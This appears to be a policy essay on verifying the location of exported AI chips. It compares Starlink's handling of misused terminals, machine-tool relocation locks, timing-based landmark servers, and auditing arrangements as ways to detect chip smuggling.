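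On 21 October a Starlink executive, Lauren Dreyer, announced that the company had "proactively identified and disabled" more than 2,500 terminals near suspected scam centres. The Record's *SpaceX disables more than 2,000 Starlink devices used in Myanmar scam compounds* noted that she did not say when. Either SpaceX disabled them before AFP's report, having found the problem itself and kept quiet about it, or it disabled them afterwards, which would make "proactively" an overstatement.

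SpaceX apparently chose which terminals to disconnect in Myanmar by their location, and no government is known to have given it a list of approved users. It could act on location data when it wanted to. But Myanmar was an easier case than Ukraine, because wrongly disconnecting a household near a scam compound does less harm than wrongly disconnecting a Ukrainian artillery unit.

The most useful evidence for separating the two explanations would be a dated record of which terminals Ukraine reported to SpaceX and when each one lost service. If Ukraine had reported a terminal whose number its troops photographed in a captured Russian trench, SpaceX would not have had to guess whose it was, and leaving it or others on the same account active for months would point to a weak incentive. It would also help to know when Ukraine first offered a usable list. The difficulty of telling friend from enemy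 would be a poor excuse if SpaceX had such a list in 2024 and ignored it, but a much better one if Ukraine could not produce it until early 2026.

The evidence so far slightly suggests that SpaceX's incentive was weak. By April 2024, officials had reportedly said that many terminals were still active despite their pleas to SpaceX, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon working with Ukraine, SpaceX to prevent Russian exploitation of Starlink* (2024). The front line explains why SpaceX did not switch off whole areas, but it explains less well why SpaceX left on terminals that officials had specifically complained about.

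### Using a list for chips

From the start, SpaceX could see roughly where its terminals were, but the public learned of the Russian ones from Ukrainian intelligence, journalists and other outsiders. In January 2026, Nordsint (2026) was still tracing Russian purchases through product-conformity filings. The seller's access to location data did not by itself lead to early public reporting.

SpaceX moved much faster once Ukraine supplied a list, but the list alone can't explain the change, because SpaceX had imposed the speed limit before the list was ready and Ukraine had been asking for one since 2024. An approved list lets a seller act without guessing who its customers are, but someone still has to persuade the seller to act. In this case, that seems to have taken a drone over Kyiv and a personal appeal to Musk.

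BIS already has part of such a list for chips, since exporters name the buyer and destination when they apply for a licence. If BIS also recorded each chip's serial number and approved site, the chipmaker's staff would only have to notice that a chip approved for Kuala Lumpur was replying from somewhere else, rather than decide whether a customer was honest. A list would also help inside China, where location alone can't show whether an H200 was smuggled or sold by Nvidia under licence.

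The Ukrainian registrations under false names suggest how smugglers would respond. A front company could get its chips onto the list by naming a real data centre it did not plan to use. BIS would need to check that the buyer had space and power there, and repeat the check after delivery.

Chipmakers also have less power over a diverted product than SpaceX does. SpaceX could cut off every unlisted terminal and leave honest owners to come forward and do most of the work of proving who they were. A smuggled chip keeps working without any contact with Nvidia, and Nvidia rejects remote shutdown.

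### Machine tools that lock when somebody moves them

Machine tools cut metal into precise parts, and governments control the best ones because they can make components for missiles and nuclear equipment. The Japanese maker Mazak fits its machines with a detector that trips when somebody moves them. The machine then won't restart until the owner gets a new code from Mazak, according to American Machinist's *Yamazaki Initiative Supports Social Responsibility and Export Compliance*. DMG MORI, another maker, says it equips all its machines with GPS-based relocation detectors. The Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association's guidance for buyers (2024) describes written commitments to the trade ministry not to export a machine without first consulting its supplier. It is unclear whether the ministry also requires the detectors, and Mazak presented them as its own initiative. Mazak had reason to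 be careful, because in 2007 another Japanese company, Mitutoyo, was fined and barred from some exports for three years over export violations, and four former executives received prison sentences, according to American Machinist's *Mazak Makes a Stand on Export Control Compliance*.

Unlike a silent tracking system, the lock gives an honest owner a reason to contact the maker before using the machine at a new site. But the maker still decides whether to issue the code and whether to tell the government about a suspicious request. Judging how well the detectors work would require knowing how many owners asked for codes, how many the makers refused and how many machines restarted without one. A similar lock on AI servers would have to start only after installation, since servers travel before their first use. Strong vibration can also stop a machine that nobody has moved, so a false alarm could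 idle an honest customer's data centre until the chipmaker responded.

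## Proposals to send chip signals to a government or an independent checker

SpaceX and the machine-tool makers decide for themselves what to do when one of their products turns up in the wrong place. Several proposals for AI chips would take at least part of that decision away from the seller. CSET's September 2026 report recommends making one organisation responsible for knowing where each chip should be and checking that it is there, even if the chip changes hands several times. An outside operator would run the servers, whichever organisation was responsible.

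CSET would let companies choose their own method at first, and BIS could later require whichever worked best. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise, one of the CSET report's three authors, says a method must be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. He thinks only timing signals and physical inspections currently meet all four requirements.

### Servers, keys and distance estimates

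A technical design from IAPS shows which parts of a timing system somebody has to control. It works roughly as follows:

1. During manufacturing, the chipmaker gives each chip a secret key and a certificate that vouches for it.
2. The chip connects to one landmark server, which passes the chip's address to other landmarks near the place where the chip should be.
3. Each landmark sends the chip about 20 messages and keeps the fastest reply.
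4. Each landmark converts that time into a distance, signs the result and shares it with the other landmarks.
5. The system combines the distances into a region where the chip probably is. It flags a chip only if suspicious results persist for hours or days.

The secret key stays inside the chip, so the chipmaker never has to hand it to BIS or an auditor. But the chipmaker issues the certificates, and a dishonest employee could issue a second one for the same chip. A program in Malaysia could then respond to checks in place of a chip that is actually in Shenzhen. An outside checker could prevent this by collecting a list of certificates when the chips leave the factory and rejecting any certificate that isn't on the list.

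Whoever runs the landmarks also chooses how to turn time into distance. A reply in 10 milliseconds proves only that a chip is within 1,000 km. Internet traffic takes detours, so IAPS would measure delays between servers at known places and draw a curve that covers about 95 percent of the results. Suppose the curve shows that a chip replying in 10 milliseconds is usually within 500 km. A smuggler with a direct private cable could keep the chip 900 km away and still pass:

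2 × 900 km ÷ 200 km/ms = 9 ms

Avellar and Grunewald (2026) list such cables among the ways to cheat in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. An operator must therefore choose between a wide circle that nobody can cheat and a narrower one that a rich smuggler might be able to cheat. A chipmaker that wanted few awkward results could choose the narrow circle and accept the results without asking about such cables.

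IAPS cites experiments that located internet nodes to within 100 km in Europe, using 80 landmarks, and with similar precision in the United States, using 450. CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is still too coarse to reliably distinguish a data centre in Singapore from one just across the strait in Malaysia. The main public result for AI chips themselves is a prototype on Nvidia's H100, which Avellar and Grunewald call rudimentary. The demonstration ran on Google cloud servers, according to Transformer, so a tracking network might not need its own buildings.

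The four designs below differ in who receives the signals. Published proposals specify only some of the details, so the remaining entries complete each design in the most natural way.

| | Chipmaker | BIS | Independent checker | Several parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the landmarks | The chipmaker | BIS or its contractor | A company certified by BIS | Several operators |
| Where the keys are | In the chip, with the chipmaker's certificate | The same | The same, with a certificate list for the checker | The same, and each landmark also has a signing key |
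| Who sees the raw data | The chipmaker | BIS | The checker | The auditor, while others may hold only sealed copies |
| Who decides that a chip is out of place | The chipmaker | BIS | The checker, under rules from BIS | Anyone with the data, by applying a published rule |
| Who pays | The chipmaker | Taxpayers, or exporters through a fee | Importers or chipmakers | All of them through a levy |

### Leaving the signals with the chipmaker

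Avellar and Grunewald propose that chipmakers such as Nvidia and AMD update the chips' software and run the landmark servers, largely because BIS lacks the resources to do this itself. BIS would periodically ask exporters or customers to start a check. The largest proposed network of landmark servers would cost $12.5 million a year, or $12.50 per chip a year if it tracked a million chips. A chipmaker could easily pay that, since it sells each chip for tens of thousands of dollars.

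This design leaves the chipmaker's conflict of interest in place, because BIS would see little unless it asked. A customer with missing chips might also answer a request by blaming network problems.

Nvidia's new chief compliance officer will report to the board as well as the chief executive, according to Voltgrid News. Staff could then report a large customer without going through an executive who has a reason to protect it. But the board also answers to shareholders who benefit from the sales. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, concludes from the December hearings that outsourcing export enforcement to private companies is risky. He wants investigators to work directly with Nvidia and all its customers to find out which data centres received the chips.

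### Sending the signals straight to BIS

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that would let an outside regulator determine their location and act on it. If BIS were that regulator, it would see a missed location check as soon as the chipmaker did, so no salesperson could delay a report. BIS would also need to know where each chip was supposed to be. CNAS has proposed that companies notify BIS of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled AI chip, and these notices would supply much of that information.

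BIS would still need people to follow up. It has one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, and carries out about 1,500 checks a year on goods of every kind, according to Grunewald, in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*. Suppose there are 500 foreign data centres with AI chips, and each month 5 percent of them have a gap that nobody can explain by telephone. BIS would have to make

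500 × 0.05 × 12 = 300 visits a year

That is a fifth of the checks it now does. Computers can sort millions of signals at low cost, but people still have to inspect shipments in person, for example at a warehouse in Malaysia.

Auditors have noticed the strain on the agency. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) called on Commerce to improve its workforce planning. In June 2026, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined BIS's post-shipment checks for China and Hong Kong and gave the agency 60 days to produce a plan for carrying out its recommendations. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald expect even this not to fully close the gap.

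### The government's share of the sales

A government has no chips to sell, but it can still profit when a company sells them. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chips sold to China. That December President Trump announced that it would take 25 percent from sales of the H200. Nvidia later sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in one quarter. If the 25 percent share applied to all of them, the government would have earned

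0.25 × $2.4 billion = $600 million

This is a third more than the annual budget requested for BIS. The money would not go to BIS, and its staff would gain nothing personally by ignoring a smuggler, but the officials above them might not want to risk losing that income.

The government's share of licensed sales gives it a financial reason to stop smuggling, because it receives nothing from smuggled chips and a Chinese company that can buy smuggled Blackwells has less need for licensed H200s. But the share also gives it a reason to be lenient when a licensed Chinese buyer passes its H200s on to the military. Punishing that buyer, or suspending Nvidia's licence, would end sales from which the government takes a cut. Signals from inside China would therefore test the government's independence more than signals from Malaysia would. For now the incentive to be lenient is small, since Nvidia has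 stopped shipping the licensed chips.

Officials' wish to help American chip companies could matter more than the revenue. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, told Transformer that the White House had shifted towards prioritising those companies' market share. An official who sees Nvidia's success abroad as a national goal may be slow to embarrass the company, whether or not the Treasury gets a percentage. Commerce Department insiders have accused the department's leaders of impeding chip investigations, and sending those leaders better data would not by itself make them act.

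BIS also decides where chips may lawfully go, and its rules can have gaps. *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes officials' concern that Chinese companies had bought banned chips through overseas subsidiaries. If the rules appeared to permit those purchases, a location check would have found the chips at the locations listed in the paperwork, whether BIS or an independent checker using the same paperwork ran it.

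### What else a government could do with the data

Foreign customers may worry less about smugglers going undetected than about how the US government would use the locations of their data centres. If BIS matched timing signals to a list of owners and sites, it could see how fast a country was adding chips, which companies had the most and when a large site went offline, though not what the chips were computing. Trade negotiators, intelligence agencies and a military choosing targets would find this useful.

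The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that location checks collect far less data than chip companies already gather, which includes each chip's temperature and power use. This answers the claim that the checks are unusually intrusive, but not the objection to who would receive the data. A Malaysian bank may reasonably tell its supplier things that it would not tell a foreign government.

It would help if Congress forbade BIS to share the data except in a diversion case and required it to delete old records of chips that had passed their checks, but foreign customers would have to trust later Congresses to keep those limits. If press reports about Ukraine's Starlink service are right, Washington has already used control over someone else's equipment as leverage in an unrelated dispute. Customers also have some reason to fear that tracking will lead to remote control, because *Hardware-Enabled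 Mechanisms* also considers chips that would restrict their own operation in a forbidden place.

### Would buyers switch to Chinese chips?

Critics of tracking argue that if foreign governments came to see American chips as surveillance devices, their companies might buy from Huawei instead. The US would then lose its influence over how those companies use the chips. This argument is strongest against a design that sends data directly to an American agency.

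So far, buyers with strong reasons to choose Chinese chips have kept choosing American ones. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) reports that by 2025 developers had used Chinese chips to train only two of the 22 notable models built exclusively in China. American chips performed better, were available in larger numbers and had more mature software. Buyers of smuggled American chips preferred them enough to take on legal risk and give up ordinary supplier support.

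Most buyers would also struggle to find a substitute. Transformer describes Huawei as far behind American companies in quality and scale, and CNAS argued in May 2026 that the shortage of AI chips gives the United States greater leverage. A neocloud that refused tracking might have to wait a long time for Chinese chips or do without.

Beijing's decisions are weaker evidence against tracking than critics suggest. Tang and Tran found that allowing H200 sales did not appear to be changing China's push to make its own AI chips. If allowing those sales doesn't keep China buying American chips, leaving out tracking probably won't either.

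But none of this evidence tests the claim directly, because no government has yet required foreign data centres to send it continuous signals from their chips. A Chinese laboratory in 2025 was choosing between an untracked American chip and a weaker Chinese one. A cloud company in Thailand would be choosing between an American chip that sends signals to the US government and a Chinese chip that might send them to the Chinese government. The count of 22 models is also becoming outdated, and China reportedly planned to triple its production of AI chips in 2026.

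The nearest real case is in Saudi Arabia. *Verifying The Stack* (2026), by the consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal, states that the firm's own unit is the Commerce-approved security consultant for GPUs in Shaheen III, a supercomputer at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology. So a foreign institution was willing to accept an outside checker approved by Washington. But this is one university, and a consultant is less intrusive than a live feed to BIS.

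The claim looks weak while chips are scarce and Chinese ones are worse, but it could become much stronger while a tracking law is in force. Buyers' behaviour after the November 2026 licensing rule will provide better evidence, especially if companies in the listed countries start ordering from Huawei while similar companies elsewhere do not. In the meantime, the risk is a reason to prefer an independent checker to direct government access, if the checker is nearly as good at finding diversion.

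### Independent operators and auditors

An independent checker could run the landmark servers, as CSET recommends, or visit data centres, which Grunewald favours. Under Grunewald's proposal, importers of AI chips would have to hire a BIS-accredited, for-profit auditor, such as a large accounting firm or a company that inspects industrial goods. BIS would approve the auditor's plan and could penalise the auditor for not following it. The auditor would report any evidence of a violation to BIS.

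He estimates that 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95 percent chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months, if auditors visited larger sites more often. This would cost about $2.5 million a year, or 0.005 percent of the chips' price. BIS would need 6 to 14 full-time staff to run the programme.

The estimate implies a very low cost for each visit:

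$2.5 million ÷ (70 × 12) ≈ $3,000

A local inspector might manage that, but a team that has to fly in and open servers could not. Grunewald treats the figure as an upper bound because auditors would compete to find cheaper methods, which seems optimistic. Even at ten times the price, visits would cost $25 a year per chip, so importers could hardly call the programme unaffordable.

Signals and inspections cost about the same on these figures. Inspecting one million chips would cost as much as the smallest landmark network, and inspecting five million as much as the largest. CSET's simulations favour signals more clearly. Feldgoise told Tavenner that CSET ran more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than signals in any of them. CSET may have assumed that inspections cost more. A landmark network can also serve additional chips at little extra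 cost.

### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

An obvious weakness of Grunewald's plan is that the importer hires the auditor. An auditor that reports a client loses that client's business, and the next importer may prefer a firm known to be more lenient. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat also hired their own pollution auditors, until a group of economists tried changing the arrangement.

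Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues described the experiment in 2013 in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. It covered 473 industrial plants over two years. Under the existing system, each plant chose an auditor and paid for the audit itself. The researchers randomly moved 233 of the plants to a system with different rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
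- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Other inspectors went back to some of the plants and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but independent measurements put the figure at 59 percent. Many auditors had reported readings just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. The plants also polluted less, presumably because they expected the regulator to receive truthful reports.

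Random assignment makes this strong evidence, because the two groups of plants should otherwise have been alike. It can't show which change mattered most, since the researchers introduced several together. The auditors were also local and measured smoke, whereas a chip auditor may need permission to enter a building in another country. But the conflict of interest is the same, and Gujarat's regulator had approved the auditors even under the old system, so accreditation by BIS would probably not be enough.

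BIS could copy the reform by assigning auditors at random and paying them from a fund financed by a levy on importers. Repeating a fifth of the visits would cost about $500,000 more a year per million chips, based on Grunewald's figures. Different staff should make the repeat visits without warning. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that one defendant impersonated an assistant from a local law firm while inspectors looked at dummy servers. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to check identities and confirm that the equipment works.

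### Companies that sell tracking

GeoComply is one of the tracking companies that would profit from a mandate. In *The Chip Security Act* (2026), the company urges Congress to pass the bill, and in *Location verification for export controls*, it invites exporters to book a demonstration of its product.

After a mandate, a tracking company's incentives would depend on who chose it. If chipmakers chose, a company that raised many alarms could lose business to one that raised few, much as an honest auditor might have in Gujarat. If BIS chose, the company might exaggerate the threat to keep its contract. BIS could reduce both problems by secretly testing the service. It could move a few chips to an unapproved building, disconnect others, and pay the company based on how many of these cases it found and how many false alarms it raised.

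Consultants have a related conflict of interest. Alvarez & Marsal discloses its role in Saudi Arabia, so readers can take that role into account when the firm recommends more verification. A large accounting firm might also advise Nvidia on taxes or sell services to the cloud company it was inspecting. Accreditation rules would have to forbid such work, or at least make the firm choose between the two clients.

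### Giving several parties the same signed record

A shared record would make it harder for any one recipient to hide a failed check. The IAPS design already includes part of such a record, because the landmarks sign their distance estimates and send them to one another. The design can also tolerate some compromised landmarks. If the system accepts a location only when five of seven landmarks agree, a smuggler can't get a false location accepted by bribing the operators of two.

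Each landmark would also record the chip's number, the time and the result of every scheduled check, including "no reply", to turn the estimates into evidence about reporting. It would add a fingerprint of the previous entry, a short code computed from that entry's contents that would change if even one character did. The landmark would then sign the new entry and send copies to the chipmaker, BIS and an auditor. Web browsers rely on similarly built public logs to expose fraudulent website certificates.

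Take the earlier example of a chip near Kuala Lumpur that stops replying on 1 March, and suppose the law requires a report after 60 days without a successful check. An outsider could discover a missing report as follows:

1. On 1 March the landmarks record "no reply" as entry 5,001 and send out the copies.
2. Later checks also fail, and the landmarks record those too.
3. On 30 April the deadline passes.
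4. In May the auditor compares the list of overdue chips with the reports that BIS has received. This chip is on the first list only, so somebody has withheld a report.

If the chipmaker deleted entry 5,001 from its own copy, the fingerprint in entry 5,002 would no longer match anything. The chipmaker could recalculate every later fingerprint, but it could not forge the landmarks' signatures, and its version would still differ from the auditor's. To hide the failure, it would need help from the landmark operators and everyone else with a copy. The auditor could also use the record to show when BIS received a report, which would expose BIS if it did nothing.

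The landmarks could send BIS only the fingerprints, which nobody can turn back into the original entries, so BIS would not have to see every chip's location. Each entry would need a long random number mixed in, because otherwise BIS could guess the contents, compute the fingerprint of each guess and look for a match. If a court later ordered the auditor to hand over the full record, BIS could recompute the fingerprints and confirm that nobody had altered the record. No government would hold a running record of where a foreign customer's chips were, though the customer would still have to trust the auditor.

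### What a signed record would miss

A chip that never connects would be missing from the record, as it would be from Nvidia's dashboard. Someone must therefore compare the record with a list of every chip the factory produced and who bought it. Avellar and Grunewald propose a central register of this kind. BIS could then require an explanation for any chip that had not connected within, say, 90 days of delivery. A smuggler could still move the chip before that deadline, because timing signals can't track it during shipping and storage.

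The record would also leave out anything the chipmaker learned by other means. For example, Nvidia's staff felt that Megaspeed did not want them to look at some of its boxes, and no landmark server would have recorded that. A rule could require the company to add inspection notes to the shared record, but the record would still omit anything its staff did not write down.

The record also wouldn't show who really owned or used the chips. McGuire, citing the New York Times, reports that Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, four days after a new Singapore company took over its ownership. It had almost no money and no experience of running data centres, but the Chinese company Alibaba committed to being its main customer. Chips in its Malaysian data centres would have passed every location check. An auditor would have needed to check its accounts and customers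 to see a problem.

For chips that stay silent, Avellar and Grunewald suggest random return requests. BIS would pick serial numbers from the register and give the customer 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or similar office. If a customer had diverted a tenth of its chips, 30 requests would have a good chance of including at least one of them:

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96

Thirty chips are 0.3 percent of a stock of 10,000. Staff at one American supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45 percent of their GPUs each year because of faults, so honest customers could probably cope. Embassies would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a fake. The method's main weakness is that a well-organised smuggler could bring a requested chip back before the deadline, since a flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur takes only a few hours. But the smuggler would first have to find that chip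 among thousands, take it out of a working server and get it through customs twice.
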